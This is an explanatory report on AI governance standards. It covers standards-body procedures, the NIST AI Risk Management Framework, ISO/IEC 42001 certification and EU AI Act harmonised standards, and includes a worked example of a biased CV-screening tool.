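# Best-practice standards for developing and using AI: what exists and how far it is settled

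## What standards are, who writes them and what would make them settled

Best-practice standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are published documents that describe how organisations should build, test and use AI systems. Governments, international standards bodies and AI companies have written many of them since the late 2010s. Most are voluntary, and they range from a single page of values to long lists of requirements for auditors to check.

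People who work on AI policy disagree about how far to rely on these documents. Some think a usable general baseline already exists and that companies and governments should rely on it now. Others would write standards only for particular sectors, such as medicine, where the product and its dangers are easier to define. A third group thinks the science of testing AI is too young for general standards and would wait. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about the word "standard", which in ordinary speech can mean anything from a company's promise to an act of parliament.

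In the narrower sense, a standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something and that a recognised body has adopted through a formal process. *European Standards*, an explainer from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's three official standards bodies, gives a similar definition. It adds that standards should rest on "consolidated results of science, technology and experience", which is harder to meet for AI than for most products.

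### Five kinds of document

Principles are the most general kind of standard. In May 2019 the governments of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles on matters such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Governments that endorse the principles make a political commitment, but companies are not required to follow them.

Guidance is advice from a government, company or other body that has not been through a formal standards process. A typical example is NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US government's measurement institute on how to test language models (the systems behind chatbots) with automated sets of questions. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary, so a company may follow only some of them.

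A code of practice is a set of commitments that organisations sign. The European Commission published the best-known AI example, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the law behind the code applies to companies whether or not they sign. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the law, while companies that don't sign have to find another way.

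ISO/IEC 42001:2023 is probably the formal standard that AI companies mention most. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. It has no force until an organisation adopts it, a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it.

Laws are binding even on those who haven't agreed to them. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers that put AI systems on the market, which it calls providers, and on organisations that use those systems in their own work, which it calls deployers. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU that sell there, and regulators can fine those who break it.

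A voluntary standard can become compulsory without any change to its text. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) says this can happen through treaties, national mandates, government purchasing rules and market pressure. If a health ministry buys only from certified suppliers, certification is in effect compulsory for a firm that depends on health contracts. Cihon also notes that customers never see a laboratory's basic research, so they cannot reward the laboratory for doing it safely. Laboratories would need some reason other than market pressure to adopt standards for that work.

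### How standards bodies make a standard

The procedures differ in detail, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a British introduction, lists six common stages: proposal, drafting, comment and voting, approval, publication, and review. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country, is a good example.

A project begins with a vote on whether it is needed. Two-thirds of the committee's voting members must approve, and at least four countries must supply experts, according to *ISO文書作成工程*, a chart of the process from SJAC, Japan's aerospace industry association. An undated ISO page gives the thresholds as a simple majority and five countries, probably because it predates a change in the rules. The experts then form a working group and write a draft, acting as individuals rather than as representatives of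 the countries that nominated them. The parent committee comments on successive drafts until it reaches consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on points of substance, and which does not require unanimity.

In the enquiry stage, which comes next, every ISO member receives the draft, shows it to interested parties in its own country and has 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Suppose participating members vote 21 to 9 in favour and other countries vote 8 to 2 in favour. The participating members' 70% support is enough, but 11 of the 40 votes are negative, which is more than a quarter, so the draft fails and goes back for more work. According to an ISO guide hosted by Norway's standards body (standard.no, 2024), an approved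 draft normally goes straight to publication, though the committee's leaders can add a final vote. Within five years of publication, the members decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard.

European standards are developed in much the same way, but national bodies have stronger obligations at the start and end of the process. When CEN or CENELEC accepts a project, national bodies must stop their own work on the subject. When the standard is published, the members in 34 countries must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* describes the goal as consensus among industry, public authorities and civil society. Within the working group, the convenor judges whether there is consensus, with the group's agreement. After the enquiry, CEN counts the votes of national members. This vote is good evidence that countries agree,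 but weaker evidence that the people a standard affects had much say in it.

According to CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, an ordinary European standard took 2.6 to 2.7 years to draft in 2024. A harmonised standard, which the European Commission requests and later cites in the EU's Official Journal, took an average of 6.1 years from request to citation. CEN and CENELEC, who were answering a complaint that standards take eight years, attribute about half of that time to the Commission. At the 2024 average, a harmonised standard requested when ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 would be cited around the start of 2029.

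CEN and CENELEC are trying to develop standards faster. Under the timetable in their *Improving the EN Development Process*, from the last quarter of 2026 votes on new projects and final votes will shrink to four weeks. From early 2027, a draft that passes its enquiry will go directly to publication unless the committee makes technical changes. The reform removes a second review of unchanged texts, which seems a small loss, but it does not reduce the delay caused by the Commission.

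### Standards for a process and standards for a product

Cihon distinguishes process standards from product standards, and the difference matters a good deal for what a certificate is worth. A process standard governs how an organisation works, including who is responsible for what, which risks it reviews and what records it keeps. ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, is a process standard. A product standard covers properties of the product itself, such as how robust a neural network is to small changes in its input.

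A company can therefore hold a valid certificate for its process and still sell a product that works badly. The auditor confirms that the company assigned duties and reviewed risks, but does not measure, for example, how often its software misses a tumour.

Many product standards for AI, such as ISO/IEC 4213 on classification systems, give methods for measuring performance but set no passing score. Two laboratories that use the same method should get comparable results, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough for a hospital or a hiring office.

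### The bodies and their output

Seven bodies or groups of bodies account for most of the formal documents that matter internationally.

| Body | Remit in AI | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | International AI standards; a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European AI standards, above all those that support the EU AI Act | Voluntary for companies; harmonised standards carry a legal benefit |
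| ETSI | European telecoms and digital standards, including the security of AI | As for JTC 21 |
| IEEE | Engineers' professional association; ethics and design of autonomous systems | Voluntary |
| ITU | United Nations telecoms agency; AI in networks and related services | Recommendations, binding only where a country writes them into law |
| NIST and CAISSI | US guidance on measuring and managing AI; tests of the most capable models | Voluntary; neither is a regulator |
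| China's standards bodies | National AI standards under the State Administration for Market Regulation | Mandatory standards (coded GB) bind by law; recommended ones (GB/T) are voluntary |

In July 2026 both SC 42 and JTC 21 had more standards in development than published. SC 42 had published 44 and had 48 in development, while JTC 21 had published 18 and had 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority. The two committees' totals can't be added together, because JTC 21 also adopts SC 42's texts as European ones. The published totals also somewhat overstate the number of standards, because they include technical reports, which inform readers but set no requirements. Three of the five JTC 21 publications that the data sheet lists as major are reports. The other two are a standard on the competence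 of AI ethicists and EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC announced in July as the first standard in support of the AI Act. JTC 21's standards on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias were still drafts.

China takes part in SC 42 and is also promoting its national standards abroad. At a press conference on 24 November 2026, its market regulator announced that it had issued foreign-language versions of 15 national AI standards, including some in Khmer and Lao, and would have another 78 translated into 12 languages. The first 15 cover subjects such as large models and server performance, and officials want them to lower the cost of certifying Chinese models and computing equipment overseas, as the Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported in *市场监管总局：我国牵头制定的人工智能数据质量国际标准被欧盟采纳* (2026). China has also begun joint standards projects with Laos and Cambodia and signed a memorandum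 with Russia. At the same press conference, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said that EU bodies had adopted a Chinese-led international standard on data quality as an important reference for judging compliance. EU bodies did adopt the standard, but European bodies often adopt ISO/IEC texts, and adoption alone gives a text no special standing under the AI Act.

### The American centre's three names

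One US organisation appears in citations under three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was to remain part of NIST (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST lists the releases from all three periods together.

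The latest name is part of a change in vocabulary across the US government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), agencies write "SI" for "AI" in new reports, websites and policy documents, while statutes, regulations and older publications keep their wording. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so "SI" in a NIST title covers ordinary machine learning and does not imply a machine cleverer than people. This is why "SI" appears in the title of *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a later companion to the early 2026 draft of NIST AI 800-2 that is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("Uplift" is the extra ability a person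 gains from using a system.) Wiley Rein warns that the federal vocabulary may now diverge from that of international standards and state laws.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre helps industry develop voluntary standards. Under voluntary agreements with developers, it also tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It has instructions to work for US "dominance" of international standards. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would soon answer to White House staff.

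### Four tests of "settled"

A practice is settled when independent bodies agree on it, evidence shows that it works, outsiders can check whether someone has followed it, and it stays the same long enough for people to plan around it. Most of this is implicit in the definition from CEN and CENELEC, which refers to consensus, consolidated science and rules for repeated use. The outside check is an addition, included because buyers and regulators can do little with a claim that nobody can verify.

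The safety standards for household appliances pass all four tests. CENELEC's committee for them marked its fiftieth year in 2026 and works alongside an IEC committee whose main text is IEC 60335. Europe, China, Australia and New Zealand all base their national rules for kettles, irons and washing machines on that text. Such agreement counts for more when the bodies could have chosen differently. When JTC 21 adopts a text from SC 42, many of the same countries have voted on it twice, so the second approval adds less support than it appears to.

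The evidence behind the appliance rules is partly physiological. For a portable earthed appliance, IEC 60335 limits leakage current to 0.75 milliamperes, well below the 5 to 10 milliamperes at which people start to lose the ability to let go of a live object. The number of deaths the standard itself has prevented is harder to show, because household wiring and circuit breakers improved over the same decades. For AI standards, researchers are still working out how to study such effects. The economist Julia Lane wrote *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (2025) for a NIST project. In a 2026 report, NIST set out only to "sketch a possible approach" for telling whether an AI standard meets its goals.

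Testing an appliance for electrical safety is routine. A technician pushes a jointed metal probe, the size and shape of a finger, at every opening to see whether it can touch a live part, then measures the leakage current. Another laboratory will get the same result, and an international scheme lets certifiers in more than 50 countries accept one another's test reports. AI evaluation, meaning structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, is not yet this standardized. When NIST released its draft on automated tests in early 2026, it described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

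A stable standard can still change. The 2020 edition of IEC 60335 added requirements for appliances that connect to public networks, but manufacturers could keep using the shock tests they already knew. AI Standards Hub expects AI standards to need replacing more often than the usual five-year review allows. That need not be a problem if revisions add to a stable core, as they do for kettles, but if each revision overturns the core, a company that complied in good faith may find that its earlier work no longer counts towards compliance.

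Kettles are a demanding comparison for AI. Electric shock is a single hazard with well-understood physics, and a kettle does the same thing in every kitchen, while a general-purpose AI model may be used both to draft letters and to screen job applicants. Some AI practices will pass one test and fail another. For example, developers might all agree to keep a log of incidents, and an inspector could quickly confirm that the log exists, before anyone had shown that keeping one reduces incidents.

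## The case that a general baseline already exists: NIST and ISO

People who want organisations to rely on general guidance now usually point to two documents. NIST published its free AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for managing AI within an organisation, in December 2023. Both are for organisations of any size in any industry.

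### Why supporters think the baseline is ready

NIST (2023) describes its framework as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". Companies that sell help with AI governance have described it more favourably. At the launch, Navrina Singh, the chief executive of Credo AI, said that most of its customers were "really looking for a mechanism to build capacity around operationalizing responsible AI", according to Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). Braidwood (2026), in *NIST AI RMF Implementation Guide*, called it "the de facto standard for AI governance in the United States". Both run companies that gain when firms adopt the framework, so their praise is better evidence of demand than of results.

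A hospital, a bank and a recruitment agency all need to know which AI systems they use, what each one is for, who is responsible for it, how well it works and how to switch it off. They can start on all of this before researchers agree on the best way to test a language model. Where nobody has a good way to measure a risk, NIST asks the organisation to write that down, so the next manager can at least see the gap.

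Another argument against waiting comes from Schiff (2026), whose *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* draws on an analysis of more than 500 AI standards and is mostly critical of them. Schiff nevertheless points out that the research fields concerned with safety, fairness and transparency may take decades to mature, while AI is already in use almost everywhere, and concludes that "governance cannot afford to wait".

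A common core could also save firms from repeating work. A US financial company may have to satisfy the Federal Reserve's guidance on models, a bulletin from state insurance commissioners, the securities regulator's examination priorities and New York's guidance. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) calls the NIST framework the "common spine" of a programme that could satisfy all of them. The publisher is a consultancy with an interest in selling such programmes, but it acknowledges that no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule.

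### The NIST framework step by step

The framework has four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides them into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes a result, such as "mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems", and the organisation chooses how to achieve it.

The Govern function covers the whole organisation. Leaders decide how much risk to accept, assign duties, provide training, and set rules for dealing with suppliers. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, because the other functions depend on someone having the authority to act on their findings.

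Map concerns a particular system in a particular setting. The organisation writes down what the system is for, who will use it, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. By the end it should know enough to decide whether to go ahead or whether it would be more sensible to use something other than AI.

The Measure function covers testing, both before a system goes into use and regularly afterwards. Its second category is the largest in the framework, with 13 subcategories that include reliability, safety, security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. NIST wants test results to state their uncertainty, and it recommends review by people who did not build the system.

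Under Manage, the organisation decides what to do about the risks it has found. It can reduce a risk, transfer it (for example through insurance), avoid it by dropping the system, or accept it. It also plans how to respond when something goes wrong.

The table gives one action from each of the 19 categories.

| Category | Subject | One action |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1 | Policies and procedures | Keep an inventory of AI systems |
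| Govern 2 | Accountability | Make executives responsible for decisions about AI risk |
| Govern 3 | Diversity and human roles | Define who oversees each system |
| Govern 4 | Risk culture | Set up ways to test systems and identify incidents |
| Govern 5 | Outside views | Collect feedback from people outside the development team |
| Govern 6 | Suppliers | Plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems |
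| Map 1 | Context | Document the system's purpose and setting |
| Map 2 | Type of system | Document the limits of what the system knows |
| Map 3 | Benefits and costs | Examine what errors could cost, in money and otherwise |
| Map 4 | Components | Identify legal risks in third-party data and software |
| Map 5 | Impacts | Estimate how likely and how large each impact is |
| Measure 1 | Choice of methods | Record which risks the organisation cannot measure |
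| Measure 2 | Evaluation | Test for bias and document the results |
| Measure 3 | Tracking over time | Give users a way to report problems and appeal |
| Measure 4 | Quality of measurement | Ask experts in the field whether the results make sense |
| Manage 1 | Priorities | Decide whether development or use should proceed |
| Manage 2 | Benefits and harms | Give someone the job of switching off a failing system |
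| Manage 3 | Third parties | Monitor any pre-trained models in use |
| Manage 4 | Response | Tell affected communities about incidents and errors |

An organisation may choose which categories of the NIST AI RMF to apply and, once it has a governance structure, may work through the functions in any order. NIST states explicitly that the framework is not a checklist. A separate Playbook suggests practical steps for each subcategory, and these are also voluntary. This flexibility makes the framework usable by a ten-person firm, but it also means that a customer learns very little from a firm's claim to follow it. The customer would need to ask which subcategories the firm applied, and to which systems.

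### The generative AI profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page dates the profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, to 26 July 2024. It covers 12 risks. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, a third-party summary, lists them:

- information that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
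- confabulation, or confident false statements
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias
- human-AI configuration, which includes people trusting a system too much
- information integrity, which includes misinformation
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene or degrading content
- problems in components that come from suppliers

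Braidwood counts more than 200 suggested actions in the profile, which groups them by subcategory of the main framework and lists the risks each one addresses. For example, under Govern 1.1, which covers legal requirements, NIST suggests that organisations align their use of generative AI with privacy and copyright law.

The profile is fairly good evidence for the supporters' case. NIST finished the main framework around the time ChatGPT appeared, and 18 months later it was able to cover generative AI without rewriting the framework's four functions. But the profile lists more than 200 actions, which is a lot for a small company to sort through. It also predates the wide use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

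### What has changed since July 2025

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST has not yet published a new version, so version 1.0 is still current, with a notice that a revision is in progress. The framework has also kept its name, although the vocabulary in Washington has changed. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST renamed and last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

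The plan's wording applies most clearly to Govern 3, which asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risk. The revision may also affect Measure 2.12, on environmental impact, and NIST may have to revisit the generative AI profile because it covers misinformation. The plan does not name bias testing as one of its three subjects, so Measure 2.11, which covers it, could remain, perhaps reworded.

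Most of the new work has been on documents that surround the framework:

- NIST has released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile. According to KPMG, NIST envisions organisations using it together with the AI RMF and its Cybersecurity Framework, and regulators may come to treat it as a benchmark for diligence.
- On 7 April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.
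- On 2 November NIST reported on a workshop about AI incidents that had drawn more than 400 participants in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updated guidelines on incident response as future work.
- A week later NIST (2026) issued a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, this time with a focus on agents. Comments close on 18 December.

An organisation that adopted version 1.0 at the start has therefore had a stable text for almost four years, but it can't yet know how much of that text will change. The White House ordered the deletions without any finding that the practices had failed, so the framework's stability depends partly on politics.

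### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter, because an organisation that claims to conform must meet every requirement in clauses 4 to 10. These clauses follow the same order as those in ISO's widely used standards for quality and information security, so a company that already has a system for either can extend it to AI.

The organisation starts by examining its situation and deciding which of its activities the AI management system will cover (clause 4). Top management then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). In planning, the organisation assesses risks, chooses how to treat them, assesses the effects on people and sets objectives (clause 6). It must provide competent staff, other resources and proper records (clause 7), and carry out its plans and repeat the assessments (clause 8). Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits and a management review.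 The organisation must also correct any failures it finds and keep improving the system (clause 10).

In the first of these steps, a company may draw the boundary around a single product or department. A software firm could therefore hold a valid certificate that covers its customer chatbot but not the tool it uses to hire staff.

Annex A contains 38 controls, or specific measures, in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for outsiders, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B contains advice on each control under the same number, so B.10.3 covers how to carry out control A.10.3, on suppliers. The organisation doesn't have to adopt every control, but it must compare its own measures with Annex A and produce a "statement of applicability" justifying each control it has included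 or left out, whereas users of the NIST framework can skip a category without explaining why.

The impact assessment is the part that differs most from ordinary corporate risk management. A company's risk assessment may concentrate on dangers to the company, such as a lawsuit or a failed product, but in the impact assessment the company must consider what the system could do to individuals, groups and society. For example, a rejected job applicant who never complains costs the employer nothing and could easily be missing from the risk assessment, but belongs in the impact assessment. The company must repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals and whenever it expects significant changes, and keep the results.

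### How certification works

ISO writes the standard, but independent certification bodies issue the certificates. IEC (2025) calls this "a third-party conformity assessment activity". In most countries, an accreditation body checks the certifiers.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets the rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to ISO (2025), auditors of AI management "need specialised knowledge and clear rules for conducting assessments". BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, describes AI management certification as a new market that needs its own competence criteria.

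The certifier first agrees the scope with its client and works out how long the audit should take. A draft of the standard from ISO (2025) bases the audit time on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for other factors. Those adjustments matter because a small team can run software that affects millions of people. Next, the certifier chooses auditors who know enough about AI and have no conflict of interest.

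In the first stage of the initial audit, the auditors check whether the organisation's documents and plans are ready. In the second, they check whether the organisation does what these describe. Somebody who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to certify the organisation. The certifier returns at least once a year, and the organisation must renew the certificate every three years. The published standard also has rules for suspending or withdrawing a certificate and for handling complaints, according to the contents listed by ISO (2025).

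ISO published these rules in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. Certifiers that issued certificates in the meantime had only the general rules and drafts to go by, so buyers may want to ask who issued a supplier's certificate and when. A recent certificate from an accredited body is reasonable evidence that an organisation runs the management system it describes.

### Where NIST, ISO and the OECD agree

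If three bodies ask for much the same things, that suggests a common core. Five of the OECD's ten AI principles are for organisations and people that develop or use AI. They cover human well-being, rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The other five are for governments and cover matters such as research funding, skills and international cooperation.

The overlap is substantial. All three bodies want named people to be responsible for AI systems, and want organisations to manage risk throughout a system's life, tell people what they need to know about it, and protect it against failure and attack. They also expect somebody to be able to stop a system that misbehaves. The OECD strengthened its wording on this in 2024, calling for mechanisms to override, repair or safely retire AI systems. NIST covers the same point under Manage 2.4.

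NIST has also matched its framework with ISO/IEC 42001 line by line. Every subcategory in Govern, Map and Measure has at least one counterpart in the ISO standard. For example, NIST's requirement that executives take responsibility for AI risk corresponds to ISO's clauses on leadership and management review. Under both documents, organizations should monitor a system after it goes into use.

However, the three sets of guidance are less independent than they look, so some of their agreement shows only that one group of experts borrowed from another. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and an ISO/IEC standard, and took its definition of risk management from ISO. The American National Standards Institute, the US member of ISO, provides the secretariat for SC 42, the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001.

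Some of the line-by-line matches are also loose. Under Measure 2.11, NIST asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The ISO counterparts are the controls on assessing impacts on individuals and society. An employer could write an impact assessment that discusses bias at length without ever counting how many women its software rejects. NIST based the comparison on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and the list has some clerical errors. Govern 5.2 appears twice with different counterparts, and control B.2.2 is "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. The list works well as an index, but a company that meets one document may not meet the other.

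The biggest practical difference is in what an organisation has to document. The OECD principles do not require any particular record. NIST suggests many records and lets the company choose among them. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a fixed set, which an outside auditor can inspect. On testing, however, NIST goes into more detail than ISO about which properties of a system to evaluate.

### One hiring tool under both documents

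Suppose an employer buys software that screens CVs. In a trial, the software shortlists 90 of the 200 male applicants (45%) and 60 of the 200 female applicants (30%). Women are therefore shortlisted at two-thirds the rate of men, a ratio of 0.67.

The employer has duties under both documents even though it did not build the software. The table shows the main records it would keep. The ISO entries that begin with B apply if the employer has adopted the matching control in Annex A.

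| Stage | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying | Purpose, setting and relevant laws (Map 1.1); tolerance for risk (Map 1.5); policy on suppliers (Govern 6.1) | Scope of the management system (4.3); criteria for acceptable risk (6.1.1); intended use (B.9.4); checks on the supplier (B.10.3) |
| Considering applicants | Likelihood and size of each impact (Map 5.1); how recruiters oversee the tool (Map 3.5) | Impact assessment (6.1.4 and 8.4), with effects on individuals and groups (B.5.4) |
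| Testing | Test data and metrics (Measure 2.1); results on fairness, here the 0.67 (Measure 2.11) | Tests of the system (B.6.2.4); results of monitoring (9.1) |
| After the result | Decision to proceed or stop (Manage 1.1); response to the risk (Manage 1.3); risk that remains (Manage 1.4) | Treatment of the risk (6.1.3 and 8.3); management review (9.3); correction of any breach of the employer's own rules (10.2) |

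Without the test under Measure 2.11, the employer might never learn about the gap. The measures of uncertainty that NIST requests would also improve the analysis. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about 2 of every 1,000 trials of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.51 to 0.87, so a larger trial could produce a noticeably better or worse figure.

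But neither document sets a threshold for judging the 0.67. NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the employer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. If one firm sets its minimum at 0.8 and another at 0.6, the first has to act on the same result from the same software that the second can accept. Both could have complete records and pass an audit.

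The closest thing to a stopping rule is NIST's advice that development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because "severe harms are actually occurring". NIST does not define "severe". It refers organisations to existing laws and sector guidelines for risk criteria, and asks them to set their own reasonable risk tolerance where no such criteria exist.

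The United States does have such a guideline for hiring. The 0.8 threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under these guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the software would have had to shortlist 72 women instead of 60 to reach that threshold. An employer that falls short has not necessarily broken the law, since it can still try to show that the selection method is relevant to the job.

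The guidelines now carry less weight in federal enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves under the Civil Rights Act, which the order could not repeal. An employer that wants to use 0.8 as an official threshold should first confirm the guidelines' current status. Outside the United States, the figure has no legal force unless local law adopts it.

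### A good process and a bad product

The example illustrates the main criticism of both documents, since an employer can complete every record in the table and still use software that shortlists women at two-thirds of the rate for men. Schiff treats the NIST framework as a typical process-based standard and warns that such standards can lead to "superficial, or checkbox compliance" when poorly designed. ISO's more technical reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks address the product more directly, but Schiff finds that they too often fail to set precise thresholds.

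Supporters can reasonably reply that no single number could serve every organisation, because a ratio of shortlisting rates is irrelevant to software that looks for tumours or predicts demand for electricity. Even in hiring, one number can mislead. NIST points out that a system whose predictions are fairly balanced between groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities. A CV tool could pass the 0.8 test for women and still be unfair to a blind applicant who can't complete its online form. Schiff also notes that standards based on outcomes can be hard to audit and that companies may game them.

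On this view, the general documents ensure that somebody runs the test, records the result and has the authority to act on it, while the law or the sector sets the threshold. This division is sensible where a threshold exists, but many uses of AI don't have one yet. In those cases, the organisation that profits from the system also decides how much harm to others is acceptable. NIST concedes that, because thresholds are missing, there may be contexts in which its framework "is not yet readily applicable".

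The reply also depends on the assumption that good processes tend to lead to better products. This is plausible, but NIST did not claim to have shown it. When it published the framework in 2023, it left measuring any improvement in AI systems to future work, and evidence on outcomes is still limited. The strongest case for a general baseline is therefore the modest one that any organisation can use these documents today to find out what AI it has and what that AI is doing.

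European officials wanted a standard more focused on the product, so CEN and CENELEC wrote a separate quality management standard, EN 18286, for the AI Act instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001. In the United States, by contrast, some state lawmakers have offered legal protection to companies that follow the existing NIST framework.

### What SC 42 has not finished

The international committee has made the most progress on vocabulary, data quality and the management of organisations. Much of what would help people judge a particular system was still in development in July 2026, when Portail Qualité listed the committee's main projects.

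Testing is the largest gap. The ISO/IEC 42119 series will cover AI testing in general, and ISO/IEC 23282 will cover how to evaluate systems that process language. The committee is also working on a version of ISO/IEC 4213 that covers recommendation systems and other tasks as well as classification. Standards like these could make it easier for the employer in the example to compare two suppliers' results.

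The committee is drafting ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight. Both existing documents call for organisations to arrange oversight, but a recruiter who sees only the software's shortlist has no easy way to notice the qualified women it left out. Practical advice on what the recruiter should see, and when to overrule the software, would be useful. The draft's title describes it as "guidance", so it will probably recommend such measures without requiring them.

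ISO and IEC have not yet finished two documents on generative AI: a technical specification on risks (ISO/IEC TS 25568) and guidance on output quality (ISO/IEC 25590). NIST has had its own generative AI profile since 2024, so an organisation that wants general advice can use that in the meantime, although it comes from one country's government and has not been through an international vote.

Incident reporting is at an early stage at both NIST and ISO. ISO/IEC 25870 will specify what information an AI incident report should contain. At present, two companies may describe the same kind of failure so differently that nobody can count them together. After its May workshop, NIST named the sharing of incident information, and how responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users, as subjects for further work. Until these details are agreed, an employer that discovers a ratio of 0.67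 can record it under either document, but other customers of the same supplier may never hear about it.

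## The case for standards with legal force: the European Union

The European Union has tied AI standards to a law, whereas NIST and ISO publish guidance that organisations are free to ignore. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that explain in detail how to carry out those duties. Companies must carry out the duties. They do not have to follow the standards, but they gain a legal advantage if they do.

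### How the standards support the law

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by setting "essential requirements" in law and leaving the technical details to harmonised standards. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", which is open to many interpretations until someone specifies what to measure and how. Engineers are better placed than legislators to do that, and they can update a standard without amending the law.

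The legal advantage of following a standard is the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An explainer from the European Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authorities would have to show that the system breaks the law. A provider may use its own method instead, but must then show that the method is good enough. An annex to each cited standard lists which clause covers which requirement. The presumption applies only to the requirements covered by the clauses a company follows, so following the standard on data quality gives a company no protection if its human oversight is poor.

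Small companies probably have the most to gain from standards, since few of them employ lawyers who can say what "appropriate" means. Inspectors also gain if the standards are precise. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it checks whether a standard leaves no room for arbitrary choices, whether its tests are reproducible, and whether its requirements concern the product rather than the company's competence or resources. NIST's framework would not meet these criteria because it leaves metrics and thresholds to each organisation.

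The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Until there are standards for these rules, providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, but doing so does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### From the request to the first citation

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline, and later that year the Commission amended its request to match the final law.

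In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups would see each draft for final comments before it went to public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote, and JTC 21 would deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. The boards wanted the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

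CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary, although their general reform will soon drop the final vote for many other drafts too. Putting off the comments could do more harm than dropping the vote, because if a national body spots a mistake during the enquiry, companies may have to build their compliance work around it and redo that work when the next version appears.

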